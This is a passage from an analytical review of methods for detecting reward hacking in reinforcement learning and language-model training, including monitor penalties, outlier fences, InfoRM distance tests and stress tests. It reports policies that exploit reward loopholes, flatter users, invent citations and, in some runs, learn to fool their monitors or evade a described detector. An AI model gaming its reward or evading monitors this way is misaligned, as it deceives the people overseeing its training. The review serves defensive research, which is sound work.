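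To imitate imperfect monitors, the researchers randomly flipped some of the correct labels, which made the monitors 90% or 70% accurate. They also tested an AI judge and a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Exploitation rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. That penalty run used the 90% accurate monitor, and the three runs in that setting averaged 15% exploitation. At equal monitor accuracy, screening preserved about 2.3 percentage points more coding performance. These results match the trade-off described above, although three runs per setting is very few.

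A workshop paper from the same project, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added medical conversations in which the reward partly favours agreeing with the patient. Its best interventions performed about as well as training without a loophole, with no significant increase in exploitation.

The 2026 version used ten runs per setting, and its results were less encouraging. When Wong and colleagues used probes and AI judges that had not been designed around this loophole, the policy still learned to exploit it in most penalty runs. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked as well as real monitors or better, even when the real monitors had tested as equally or more accurate. The simulated errors were random, so the policy could not find a type of exploited response that reliably escaped detection. With real monitors, policies sometimes learned to exploit the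 monitor too.

### How large a penalty has to be

Wong and colleagues explain the results for simulated monitors by comparing the average reward for exploiting the loophole with that for trying to solve the problem. An exploited program earns 3.5 points, and a 90% accurate monitor takes 3 of them away nine times in ten. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time around when exploitation usually takes off, and the monitor wrongly penalises one in ten. The averages are

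Exploiting: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

Honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest attempts earn a higher average reward here. At a success rate of 20%, roughly where the model started, honest attempts and the exploit would both average 0.8. This may partly explain why easier problems helped. Without a monitor, all runs on the standard problems learned the exploit, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set.

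By the same calculation, with a 70% accurate monitor, exploiting earns 1.4 and an honest attempt earns 0.65. The penalty would have to rise from 3 to about 4.9 before an honest attempt earned more.

Penalties worth half the reward for a correct answer did not stop exploitation, and neither did monitors that flagged too few responses. But when Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the monitor's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

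They recommend setting monitors to catch as much exploitation as possible, even if this causes many false alarms. A 5% false-alarm rate would mean about 5,000 false alarms in one of their runs of roughly 100,000 responses, which is too many to read but manageable if the penalty is automatic. In the medical task, a lower threshold, easier problems and a stronger judge together reduced exploitation by 23.2 percentage points without harming performance. In a third task, writing biographies, the same changes reduced made-up facts by 86.2 points, although changes to the probe achieved only 9.

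*Countdown-Code* (2026) also supports penalties when detection is good. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to cheat. A flat penalty for detected cheating kept the cheating rate below 20% while performance on the real task continued to improve. Filtering cheating examples out of the model's earlier training data worked better, and the model almost never cheated throughout the run. Both methods needed some access to the true reward or to labels for cheating.

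### What carries over to outlier rules

None of the monitors in these experiments used the interquartile range. Such a rule would have failed on the coding task because a program that exploits the reward and a correct one both earn 3.5 points. As with other pass-or-fail rewards, the rule would flag either every success or none.

On finely graded scores, the rule would resemble the real monitors more than the simulated ones, because its errors are not random. An exploit that always scores just below the fence is never flagged. A 3 × IQR fence is also designed to avoid false alarms, but Wong and colleagues recommend the opposite for automatic penalties. The rule therefore seems better suited to choosing responses for people to read.

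The penalty calculation still applies. In the contamination example, exploited responses score 6 on average and ordinary ones 0. If the rule catches a share r of the exploited responses, the penalty must exceed 6/r for them to score worse on average than ordinary ones. This threshold is 6.8 when 1% of responses are exploited and 9.4 when 10% are. It rises to about 110 at 20%, because the rule then catches only about one exploited response in twenty.

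## What happened when these rules were tested on exploiting agents?

Shihab and colleagues built the MAD and interquartile-range rules into a system of six detectors and tested it on simulated agents, some of which were exploiting their rewards. The full system caught 82% of the exploiting episodes, and 78% of its flags were correct. However, the outlier rule on scores contributed little to that result, and it is unclear from the study how well the rule would work alone.

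### The agents and the labels

The study first appeared in July 2025. A year later, a revised version, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026), was published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It keeps the main results, adds margins of error and an analysis of mistakes, and includes a separate test on language models.

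The researchers used 15 environments: five Atari games, four movement tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, three grid mazes, and three custom environments designed to provoke exploitation. They trained agents in each one with five reinforcement learning algorithms and ten random seeds, and collected 15,247 episodes, about 20 for each of the 750 combinations. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and judged that 21.3% of these, or about 459, contained exploitation.

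The rewards came from formulas programmed into the simulators, not from learned reward models. This should make exploitation easier to detect with an outlier rule, because a bug in a simulator can produce an extremely high score. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested rarely gave such scores to text.

The researchers also needed a true objective for each environment to decide whether an agent was exploiting its reward. Three reinforcement learning researchers and two practitioners settled these objectives over three rounds of rating. They included finishing the game in Atari and using energy efficiently in MuJoCo.

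The experts' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If this figure describes the yes-or-no judgement, any two experts disagreed on about 5% of episodes. The detection system disagreed with the final labels on about 9%. The 2026 paper does not include the full instructions given to annotators, according to the *Responsible NLP Checklist* submitted with it (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026).

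### The six detectors

Each detector targets one kind of exploitation:

- **Specification gaming** (following the letter of the reward but not its purpose): flags an episode if the ratio of proxy reward to true reward is far from normal.
- **Proxy optimisation** (pursuing a measure that is a poor guide to the goal): flags a drop of more than 0.5 in the correlation between proxy and true reward.
- **Objective misalignment** (behaving in ways the designer did not intend): flags unusual sequences of three actions.
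- **Reward tampering** (interfering with the reward signal): looks for anomalies in ten statistics of the rewards, such as their variance, skewness and sudden jumps.
- **Exploitation patterns** (using bugs in the environment): flags extreme scores.
- **Wireheading** (an agent altering its own reward processing): looks for unauthorised access to the code that calculates the reward.

Only the exploitation-pattern detector uses the outlier rules. It sets "performance bounds" at the median ± 3 × MAD and flags scores above Q3 + 3 × IQR or below Q1 − 3 × IQR. Neither version of the paper explains how the two rules work together. If a score has to cross both cut-offs, the MAD rule adds nothing for symmetric data, because any score outside the IQR limits is already outside the narrower MAD limits. Neither version specifies whether a "score" is the total for an episode or a single reward within it.

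The system combines the detectors through a weighted vote, in which a detector counts for more if it is confident and has been accurate before.

### The results

In the table below, precision is the share of flagged episodes that were exploiting, and recall is the share of exploiting episodes that the detector flagged. AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random exploiting episode above a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5.

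| Kind of exploitation | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | 82.3% | 87.1% | 0.847 |
| Proxy optimisation | 78.9% | 83.4% | 0.821 |
| Objective misalignment | 77.6% | 81.2% | 0.798 |
| Reward tampering | 72.1% | 74.8% | 0.763 |
| Exploitation patterns | 75.1% | 79.8% | 0.785 |
| Wireheading | 81.2% | 84.7% | 0.834 |
| Full system | 78.4% | 81.7% | 0.808 |

The abstract of the 2026 paper attributes the full system's precision and recall to its new perturbation test. But the 2025 version, which had no such test, reported the same figures for the six detectors alone.

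The researchers removed the detectors one at a time and measured the effect on F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. Without the exploitation-pattern detector, F1 fell from 0.800 to 0.789. Both figures are uncertain by about 0.02, so the change could be noise. The system would have missed about three more exploits and raised about nine more false alarms. Removing either the specification gaming detector or the proxy optimisation detector lowered F1 much more, to about 0.76.

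The drop could be small even if the score rule caught some exploiting episodes, because other detectors may have flagged the same ones. A developer who planned to use only the score rule would want to know how many of the 459 exploiting episodes it caught by itself, but the researchers did not report that number.

### How many episodes is that?

Specification gaming, proxy optimisation and objective misalignment made up 89.7% of the exploiting episodes. The other three categories, reward tampering, exploitation patterns and wireheading, made up about 47 episodes together. If all 47 were exploitation patterns and the detector caught 79.8% of them, it would have found 38 episodes, or 8% of the exploiting episodes in the dataset.

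If the 47 episodes were split evenly among the three categories, each would have only about 16. Catching 13 of 16 would give a recall of 81%, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 93%. Even if all 47 belonged to one category, the interval for a recall of 79.8% would be 66% to 89%.

Akter and colleagues give a much narrower range of 76% to 83%, which they calculated from the variation between five subsets of the data. With 16 episodes, each subset would contain only about three, so the recall in most subsets could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. By the usual formula for sampling error, a margin as small as theirs would require about 540 episodes of this kind, more than the total number of exploiting episodes in the dataset.

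### Was it a fair test?

The category's definition gives the score rule an advantage. The researchers' table of exploitation types lists "impossible performance scores" as one of the two signs of an exploitation pattern. If the experts used this sign when labelling, they would have filled the category with episodes that have extreme scores, which are what the rule flags. They might have put a bug that raised scores by a believable amount under another heading, or not labelled it at all. The 79.8% recall therefore applies to conspicuous exploits, and recall would probably be lower for exploitation in general.

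The researchers also chose some thresholds to maximise F1 on the same labelled episodes they used to report performance, although they held out whole combinations of environment and algorithm for testing. This probably inflated the results only slightly. They tried 243 combinations of five settings, and F1 stayed above 0.75 in all of them. The five settings didn't include the multiplier on the IQR or the MAD, so the study doesn't show whether a fence at 2 or 4 IQRs would have worked better.

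A more serious problem for anyone copying the system is that its detectors for specification gaming and proxy optimisation need the true reward. These two detectors cover 71% of the exploiting episodes, and removing them did the most damage. Shihab and colleagues list the need for well-defined true objectives as a limitation. Developers of language models rarely have the true reward, and any who did would have little need for outlier statistics.

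The researchers also did not report how the other four detectors perform together. The closest guide is their comparison with general-purpose anomaly detectors. Among those that needed neither the true reward nor expert demonstrations, an autoencoder did best, with an F1 of 0.696. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct ordinary sequences of states, actions and rewards, and it flags the ones it reconstructs badly. Its score is also hard to interpret, because the paper says it was trained on the 2,156 "non-hacking" episodes, but 459 of them involved exploitation.

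Other details are hard to reconcile. In the paper's example of a correct detection, an agent playing Breakout keeps collecting points while making no progress towards completing the level. In the standard game, players score only by breaking bricks, which is also how they complete the level. Akter and colleagues also report results for DQN and Rainbow on the MuJoCo tasks. Those algorithms choose from a fixed list of actions, but MuJoCo tasks use continuous ones, and the researchers don't explain in either version of the paper how they dealt with this mismatch. They refer readers to an appendix for the exact true objectives, but that appendix describes the comparison methods instead.

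An independent replication could settle some of these questions, but none seems to have appeared. The 2025 version described the detectors and data as publicly available, while the 2026 version said the code would be released "upon acceptance".

### What happens when exploitation is rare?

Suppose the full system's precision and recall are right. It caught 81.7% of 459 exploiting episodes, which is 375. Since 78.4% of its flags were correct, it must have raised about 478 flags, of which 103 were false alarms. There were about 1,697 ordinary episodes, so the false-alarm rate was

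103 / 1,697 = 6.1%

That is tolerable when a fifth of all episodes involve exploitation. If only 1% do, the system would catch 817 of the 1,000 exploiting episodes in every 100,000. It would also wrongly flag about 6,030 of the 99,000 ordinary ones, so only 12% of its flags would be right.

The real false-alarm rate may be higher. In their discussion of mistakes, Akter and colleagues mention an overall false-positive rate of 18%, which would have reduced precision on the labelled episodes to about 55%. The AUC points the same way. A detector that only sorts episodes into flagged and unflagged, with ties broken at random, has an AUC of

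(1 + recall − false-alarm rate) / 2

A recall of 81.7% and a false-alarm rate of 6.1% give 0.88. The reported AUC is 0.808, which would correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 20%. (A figure caption in the 2025 version gives yet another AUC, 0.863.)

| Share of episodes exploiting | Flags that are right, at 6.1% false alarms | Flags that are right, at 18% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 21.3% | 78% | 55% |
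| 10% | 60% | 34% |
| 1% | 12% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The last row is close to the 0.09% starting rate in Wong and colleagues' coding benchmark. To catch exploitation that early, a developer would have to check about 75 flags to find one real case, even at the lower false-alarm rate.

Reducing exploitation also makes the flags less reliable. In three further simulations, of a recommendation system, a competitive game and a robot, the researchers' countermeasures cut exploitation from 11.6–18.7% of episodes to 2.9–4.2%. At those rates, if a detector wrongly flagged 6.1% of the episodes without exploitation, only 29% to 37% of its flags would be correct.

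A stricter threshold helps somewhat. Shihab and colleagues estimate that it would raise precision to 85–90% and lower recall to 65–70%. On their data, this implies a false-alarm rate of about 2% to 3%. If 1% of episodes involved exploitation, 17% to 25% of flags would be correct, but the system would miss about a third of the exploits.

These figures describe all six detectors voting together, and the score rule alone could be more precise. Its category contained at most 47 of the 2,156 episodes, so its precision of 75.1% was already for a rare target. If the researchers tested it on the whole dataset, it raised at most about 13 false alarms, a rate of 0.6%. But a detector with that rate and a recall of 79.8% should have an AUC of about 0.90, and the reported figure is 0.785. The published numbers would be consistent if nearly half of the test episodes had been exploiting. In that case the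 false-alarm rate was about 23%, and the rule would raise too many false alarms to be useful for finding rare exploits.

### What the system got wrong

Akter and colleagues examined 50 false alarms and 50 misses by hand. Useful exploration caused 42% of the false alarms, naturally noisy rewards caused 28%, and agents that were simply performing badly caused 18%. In one case of useful exploration, a simulated cheetah tried running backwards early in training. The action-sequence detector flagged this as misalignment, but the attempt eventually led to a 12% gain in energy efficiency.

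The paper links these errors to other detectors, so they don't show what causes the score rule's false alarms. That rule can also flag a real improvement, though.

Of the misses, 38% were subtle specification gaming in which the proxy and true rewards had not diverged enough to be detected. Novel exploits, which were bugs specific to one environment that did not fit the researchers' categories, made up 26%, and gradual drift made up 22%.

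Novel exploits made up 26% of those the system missed, or roughly 22 of the about 84 misses implied by the recall figures. The share of novel exploits that it missed depends on how many the dataset contained, which the researchers did not report. If there were 30, the system missed most of them, but if there were 200, it caught almost nine in ten. The study therefore can't show how well the system detects exploitation that its designers had not foreseen.

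The researchers also looked at 50 episodes that only one or two detectors had flagged, too few detectors to meet their rule for labelling the remaining episodes. They judged 32% of these 50 to be new kinds of exploitation, 44% to be mixtures of known kinds, and 24% to be noise. A flag from a single detector might therefore be worth checking. In one of the new strategies, agents deliberately lost early in a competitive game to mislead their opponents. Those early losses would produce low scores, which a fence that checked only for high scores would miss.

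Exploitation emerged gradually in 67% of cases, over 200 episodes or more, and a rolling fence is likely to miss these cases. It appeared suddenly in 24%, within 10 to 20 episodes, and came and went in the other 9%.

The proportions of sudden and gradual cases depended on the training algorithm. With A3C, which explores aggressively, 34% of cases were sudden. With SAC, which explores more cautiously, 78% were gradual. The KL penalty might likewise make language models' exploits develop gradually, but this study did not test that.

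### Moving to a new environment

The researchers next calibrated the detectors on one family of environments and tested them on another without adjustment. F1 was 0.79 to 0.82 when the family stayed the same and 0.64 to 0.72 when it changed.

The score rule transferred poorly. Its performance fell by 22%, compared with 8% to 12% for the two detectors that use the true reward. Akter and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on environment-specific performance limits. Scores in Pong, for example, run from −21 to 21, so a fence calculated from them would flag every well-trained agent in the cheetah task, where scores can reach the thousands.

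A developer can calculate new fences for each environment, but would first need a clean reference set from it.

### Hide-and-seek

The researchers also applied their system to three well-known cases of exploitation. The specification gaming detector flagged a boat-racing agent that circled to collect checkpoints without finishing the race. The action-sequence detector flagged a Tetris agent that paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. The exploitation-pattern detector identified four of the five documented exploits in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game.

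*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes that game, in which a team of hiders tries to stay out of sight of a team of seekers in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. After 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because agents could move themselves even when off the ground. A summary by Packt Hub lists three other surprises: hiders who ran away endlessly with a box, hiders who used a physics glitch to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers who launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp. Akter and colleagues don't name the five exploits they counted.

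Most of these exploits would be hard to detect with a rule based on the score. At each step, the seekers earn 1 point if they can see any hider and lose 1 point if they can't, and the hiders get the opposite. A surfing seeker who spots a hider earns the same 1 point as a seeker who spots one after walking through the door. A game has 240 steps, and the first 40% carry no reward, so a team that stays inside the arena always scores between −144 and 144. If the seekers' quartiles were −40 and 40, the wide fence would be at 280, which such a team could never reach.

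The score rule could work if one team had been losing almost every game. If the seekers' scores had quartiles of −140 and −120, their fence would be at −60, and their first successful surfing games would cross it. But their first successful games after learning to climb a ramp would cross it too, and the researchers regarded ramp climbing as ordinary tool use.

Baker and colleagues warned that reward is not enough to measure progress in such games, because it may not show whether both teams are improving or neither is. They also tracked how far the boxes moved, a more relevant measure, but it rose only slightly when surfing emerged.

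Five exploits is also a very small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for detecting four of them is 38% to 96%. The exploits were already famous. The researchers did not report how many ordinary games the detector flagged, which matters because a detector that flagged every game would have found all five exploits.

Akter and colleagues explain that the detector found the exploits because agents reached "impossible positions or velocities", so it was checking how the agents moved. This is modest evidence for putting limits on an agent's position and speed, but it doesn't test whether fences on the reward would have caught any exploits.

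## Do outlier tests on other signals do better than tests on the score?

Some tests on other signals do better, at least on text. Several signals change when a language model starts exploiting its reward, while the score keeps rising. But researchers have mostly tested these signals on kinds of exploitation they already knew about, and none of the studies below compared its signal with a fence on the score.

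Training raises the score whether the policy is improving or exploiting the reward model, so a second signal can be better evidence of exploitation. Suppose a second signal changes in 60% of runs that teach the policy an exploit and only 5% of runs that improve it. Observing that change multiplies the odds of exploitation by 12, which raises a 10% probability to 57%.

This advantage lasts only while the policy isn't trained on the second signal. If a developer adds that signal to the reward, the policy will learn to shift its value too.

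### How InfoRM measures distance

A reward model first converts a response into a long list of numbers, called its latent representation, and then computes a score from it. Two responses with the same score can have very different lists. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for outliers among these lists.

Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into just 128 or 256 numbers and calculates the score from those. Its training objective is to maximise

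I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the text, S is the short list and Y is the labellers' choice. The first term measures how much the list reveals about the choice. The second measures how much else it reveals about the text. In practice, the network gives each number in the list a mean m and a standard deviation s, and pays a penalty of

½ × (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

A number that carries no information has m = 0 and s = 1, and its penalty is zero. With m = 2 and s = 0.5 the penalty is 2.3 nats, or 0.23 after multiplying by the recommended β of 0.1. Using the number this way lowers the network's total loss only if it improves predictions of labellers' choices by more than the penalty. The network should therefore discard details that don't help it predict those choices, such as length.

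The detector then compares new responses with the initial policy's. It calculates the mean μ of the initial policy's lists and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new list s is

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

For a single number, d² is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. For several numbers, it is also larger when their combination is unusual. Suppose a list contains two numbers, length and detail, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A response that is 2 above average on both has a d² of 4.2. A response that is 2 above average on length and 2 below on detail has a d² of 80, although neither number is extreme by itself.

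If the initial policy's lists follow a multivariate normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are numbers in the list. We can then calculate each response's tail probability, the chance that an ordinary response would be at least as far away. In the two-number example, this probability is e^(−d²/2), which is 12% for the first response and almost zero for the second. With 128 numbers, ordinary responses have an average d² of 128, and 1% of them have a d² above 168.

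The final output is the share of responses with a tail probability below 0.01, which Miao and colleagues call the Mahalanobis outlier proportion (MOP). Without exploitation, MOP should still be about 1%, or 10,000 flagged responses in a run of a million. That is far too many to read, so MOP is better suited to batches than to single responses. A batch of 1,000 should contain about 10 flagged responses, and 30 would be a clear sign that the policy's responses had changed.

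Miao and colleagues add a mapping of the lists that makes exploited responses stand out more, and a filter that removes the most distant reference responses so that the rest look closer to normal. The filter also shrinks the estimated spread, so the test may flag more than 1% of ordinary responses.

### What InfoRM's detector found

Miao and colleagues tested the detector on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as exploited if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question.

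In every setting, responses that exploited the reward model were much further from the initial policy's responses than the trained policy's normal responses were. The MOP stayed low early in training, then rose sharply as outliers appeared. Using the MOP to decide when to stop training Llama 2 against a standard reward model produced a policy that beat one trained with a KL penalty.

This is better evidence than there is for fences on a reward model's scores, but the labels make the task easier because repetitive, evasive and off-topic responses look unlike ordinary ones. A fluent answer about a nonexistent law meets none of GPT-4's three criteria, so it would count as normal. The evidence is also mostly plots of the two groups, which are harder to use than precision and recall for predicting how many flags would be right.

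On Llama 2, the groups overlapped heavily when measured by straight-line distance, and only the Mahalanobis distance separated them clearly. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had used straight-line distance in an earlier detector. The detector grouped the trained policy's responses into clusters, multiplied each cluster's size by the distance from its centre to the nearest response by the initial policy, and added up the results.

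In one run against a standard reward model, this total jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. But it has no natural threshold, since doubling the number of responses roughly doubles it. The MOP, by contrast, has an expected value when nothing is wrong. Miao and colleagues also acknowledged that the total responded with some delay and required running the models on test data.

Neither version works with every reward model. In a standard reward model's latent space, outliers did not reliably correspond to exploited responses. One likely reason is that variation in irrelevant numbers hides the exploit's effect. Suppose an exploit shifts only one number, by 4 standard deviations. A test on that number alone, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would catch 92% of exploited responses. At the same false-alarm rate, the Mahalanobis test, which doesn't require knowing which number shifts, would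 catch about 9% with 128 numbers and under 2% with 4,096, a typical width for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Miao and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the distance from the reward as a penalty, which seems to have helped. On one set of safety prompts, GPT-4 preferred the penalised Llama 2 policy in 39.2% of comparisons and the policy trained on InfoRM alone in 16.3%, with the rest tied. The penalised policies also had a low MOP, but that is weak evidence of good behaviour because they were trained to keep the distance small. InfoRM is a more independent check when it is used to monitor a policy being trained against a different reward model.

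### Would a robust fit help?

Outliers in the reference set distort its mean and covariance, which makes them harder to detect, just as they distort the mean and standard deviation of a single score. If a share p of the reference set is copies of one exploited response, the d² of that response cannot exceed (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.6% this limit is 166, just below the cut-off of 168 for 128 numbers, so the test misses every copy. By comparison, the interquartile-range fence in the earlier contamination example worked until about one score in eight was exploited.

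The *minimum covariance determinant* is a robust alternative. It searches for the half of the data with the most compact covariance matrix and calculates the mean and covariance from that half, so the other half cannot distort the result.

A robust fit matters less for InfoRM because its reference responses come from the initial policy, before any training against the reward model. In Wong and colleagues' coding benchmark, for example, the initial policy used or tried to use the loophole in only 0.09% of responses. At that rate the limit on d² is about 1,110, so the test could still flag the exploit. A robust fit would matter much more if the developer kept updating the reference set with the trained policy's responses.

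A large reference set may matter more than a robust fit. A covariance matrix for 128 numbers has 8,256 separate entries to estimate. With 1,000 normally distributed reference responses, the test would flag about one in seven ordinary new responses instead of one in 100. With 10,000, it would flag about one in 70. Fitting to only half of the responses makes these false flags more common.

### Hidden states and disagreement

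The policy's *hidden states* are the numbers that each of its layers computes while processing a response. Huang and colleagues found that these carry information about quality. Hidden states differed more between a response people preferred and one they rejected than between two preferred or two rejected responses, and the difference grew in deeper layers. Responses with similar hidden states also tended to get similar reward scores.

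Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, corrects the reward model rather than flagging outliers. It feeds the policy's last-layer hidden states into the reward model and retrains a small part of that model after each policy update. R2M raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on a chat benchmark and by 6.3 points on summaries.

The retraining uses no new human judgements. It treats the highest-scoring response in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. If the reward model overrates apologies, an apology may be treated as the preferred response, and the update could reinforce the mistake.

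A developer could apply the Mahalanobis test to hidden states, but the network that produces them changes throughout training. A large distance might therefore mean that the responses have changed or only that the network has. Running the initial policy's responses through the current network would give a fairer reference set. Even then, hidden states that track the reward score would be a less independent check on it than a developer would want.

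Disagreement among reward models can be measured without access to the policy's internals. Coste and colleagues found that using an ensemble in training reduced over-optimisation, and an ensemble can also flag responses on which its members disagree. In the earlier example, one of five reward models gave a response 7 and the others gave it 2, so the variance was 4. If all five had given it 7, the variance would have been zero, so this signal misses errors that all the models share. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some errors.

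A stronger judge from a different model family should share fewer of the weaker judge's errors. *Rubric Dropout* uses one every 20 training steps to check a policy trained against a weaker judge. Both judges grade the same responses to questions unlike those in training, and the researchers record the share of rubric criteria that the weaker judge accepts and the stronger one rejects. This share is more informative than variance because it shows the direction of the error, but the developer needs a stronger judge they can trust.

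### The policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI found a signal that requires no second judge during training (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy to answer medical and science questions. An AI judge, which they call a verifier, checked each answer against a written rubric. They compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both against a panel of three frontier models.

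They measured exploitation as the share of criteria that all three panel members rejected, among those for which the policy had gained credit since the previous checkpoint. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

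The *self-internalization gap* tracks progress without the panel. The researchers show the policy the rubric and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric in front of it:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative. For example, if the average log-probability is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. If training moves the gap to −0.1, the policy has learned to answer much as it would if it could see the rubric. A policy that is only learning to fool the verifier is less likely to move the gap toward zero.

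In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak verifier, the gap came closest to zero midway through training, then levelled off or widened while the training reward kept rising. With the strong verifier, it kept closing until the end. The gap's best point was always within 100 training steps of the panel's.

Results on HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, supported this pattern. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy kept improving. However, smooth curves are more likely than noisy ones to correlate highly, and each setting had only one training run. The agreement on when to stop is more convincing, especially since it also held for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

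The gap cannot reveal a flaw in the rubric itself. On medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong verifier to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% penalised errors or other undesirable content. The gap kept closing because the policy was learning what the rubric rewarded.

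### Changing the response and scoring it again

The Evaluator Stress Test, which Akter and colleagues added to their earlier detection system, changes a response and measures how its score reacts. For language models, the test creates five versions with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and five versions with the same format but paraphrased or condensed content. If F is the average drop in score from changing the format and C is the average drop from changing the content, the test calculates

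G = F / (F + C + a tiny constant)

and flags the response if G exceeds 0.6. If changing the format lowers a score by 0.6 and changing the content lowers it by 0.2, G is 0.75 and the test flags the response. If the drops are the other way round, G is 0.25.

The formula has a problem when a change raises the score. In Akter and colleagues' example of exploitation, F is 0.31 and C is −0.12, so G is 1.63, even though they describe G as lying between 0 and 1. The test would still flag that response, but if C were −0.4, G would be about −3.4 and the response would pass. The content versions must also keep the original meaning, so a good judge might barely change its score, leaving C close to zero and the ratio unstable.

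The researchers tested the method on four tasks: summarisation, instruction following, safety and long answers with citations. They used two methods to train Llama 3 policies of two sizes against two AI judges. Three people labelled each of 1,200 response pairs, and about 17% of the pairs involved exploitation.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Response length alone | 0.534 |
| Disagreement among reward models | 0.687 |
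| Full system without the stress test | 0.694 |
| Full system | 0.734 |

The full system had a higher F1 than ensemble disagreement (0.734 versus 0.687), but it also includes two detectors besides the stress test. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and the other checks whether correct answers rest on valid reasoning. The stress test accounts for 0.04 of the F1, not much more than the reported uncertainty of 0.03.

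Akter and colleagues elsewhere give an overall F1 of 0.763, but that equals the result for their best combination of task and judge, so it can't be the average across all eight combinations. That average is about 0.74, so 0.734 is more believable.

The test's main limitation is that someone has to guess what the policy is exploiting. The researchers collected 150 examples each of three exploits that do not depend on format, and measured the share that each method caught:

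| Kind of exploitation | Stress test | Judge–human correlation | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident falsehoods | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Flattering agreement | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

Changing a response's format does not expose an invented citation, because the citation is false in any format. Tracking the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings works better, because the judge keeps giving high scores to answers that people rate poorly. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the tracker raised an alarm at the fourth. Across all conditions, the typical warning came three checkpoints before people began preferring the policy's responses less than half the time.

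These results need some caution. A correlation describes a batch of responses, so it is unclear how the tracker identified individual ones. Akter and colleagues also describe human checks after the initial calibration as mostly optional, but they would need new ratings to update any correlation with human ratings.

The correlation also changes little when exploitation is rare. If 1% of responses gained 3 standard deviations from an exploit, the correlation would fall only from 0.84 to about 0.80. The alarm for the GPT-4 judge required a drop of 0.15.

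The stress test's F1 fell only from 0.734 to 0.709 with three kinds of rewording that its designers had not used for calibration, such as reordering sentences. The test did worse when the researchers gave models a description of it and told them to evade it. Recall fell from 78.6% to 68.7%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 5.1% to 12.3%.

### What each signal needs

| Signal | What the developer needs | What it can miss |
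|---|---|---|
| Distance in InfoRM's latent space | A large, clean sample from the initial policy and a specially trained reward model | Exploits that resemble ordinary responses |
| Hidden states | Access to the policy's internals and a reference sample rerun as it changes | Unknown, as R2M does not use them for detection |
| Disagreement | Several reward models, or a stronger judge | Errors that the models share |
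| Self-internalization gap | The policy's log-probabilities and a written rubric | Flaws in the rubric |
| Evaluator Stress Test | A guess at the exploited feature | Exploits of any other feature |
| Judge–human correlation | New human ratings during training | Rare exploits, and those that fool people too |

A team that trains its own policy can get most of these signals, because it already has the initial policy and the log-probabilities. Human ratings are expensive, but they were the signal that helped with confident falsehoods and invented citations. A team might use the cheaper signals to decide when to pay for more ratings, for instance when MOP rises or the self-internalization gap widens.

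Each study used different policies, tasks and definitions of exploitation, so it is hard to say which low-compute signal is best. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces a test environment, CHERRL, that might make them comparable. CHERRL plants a known bias in an AI judge, so researchers can see when a policy starts exploiting that bias without relying on another model to identify it. But because people chose the bias in advance, a good result in CHERRL would not show that a detector can find an exploit nobody had thought of.

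## What has caught exploitation that nobody had described beforehand?

People have found previously unknown exploits by comparing groups of agents, searching large collections of records, and noticing a product behaving strangely. None of the discoveries below came from applying an outlier rule to scores.

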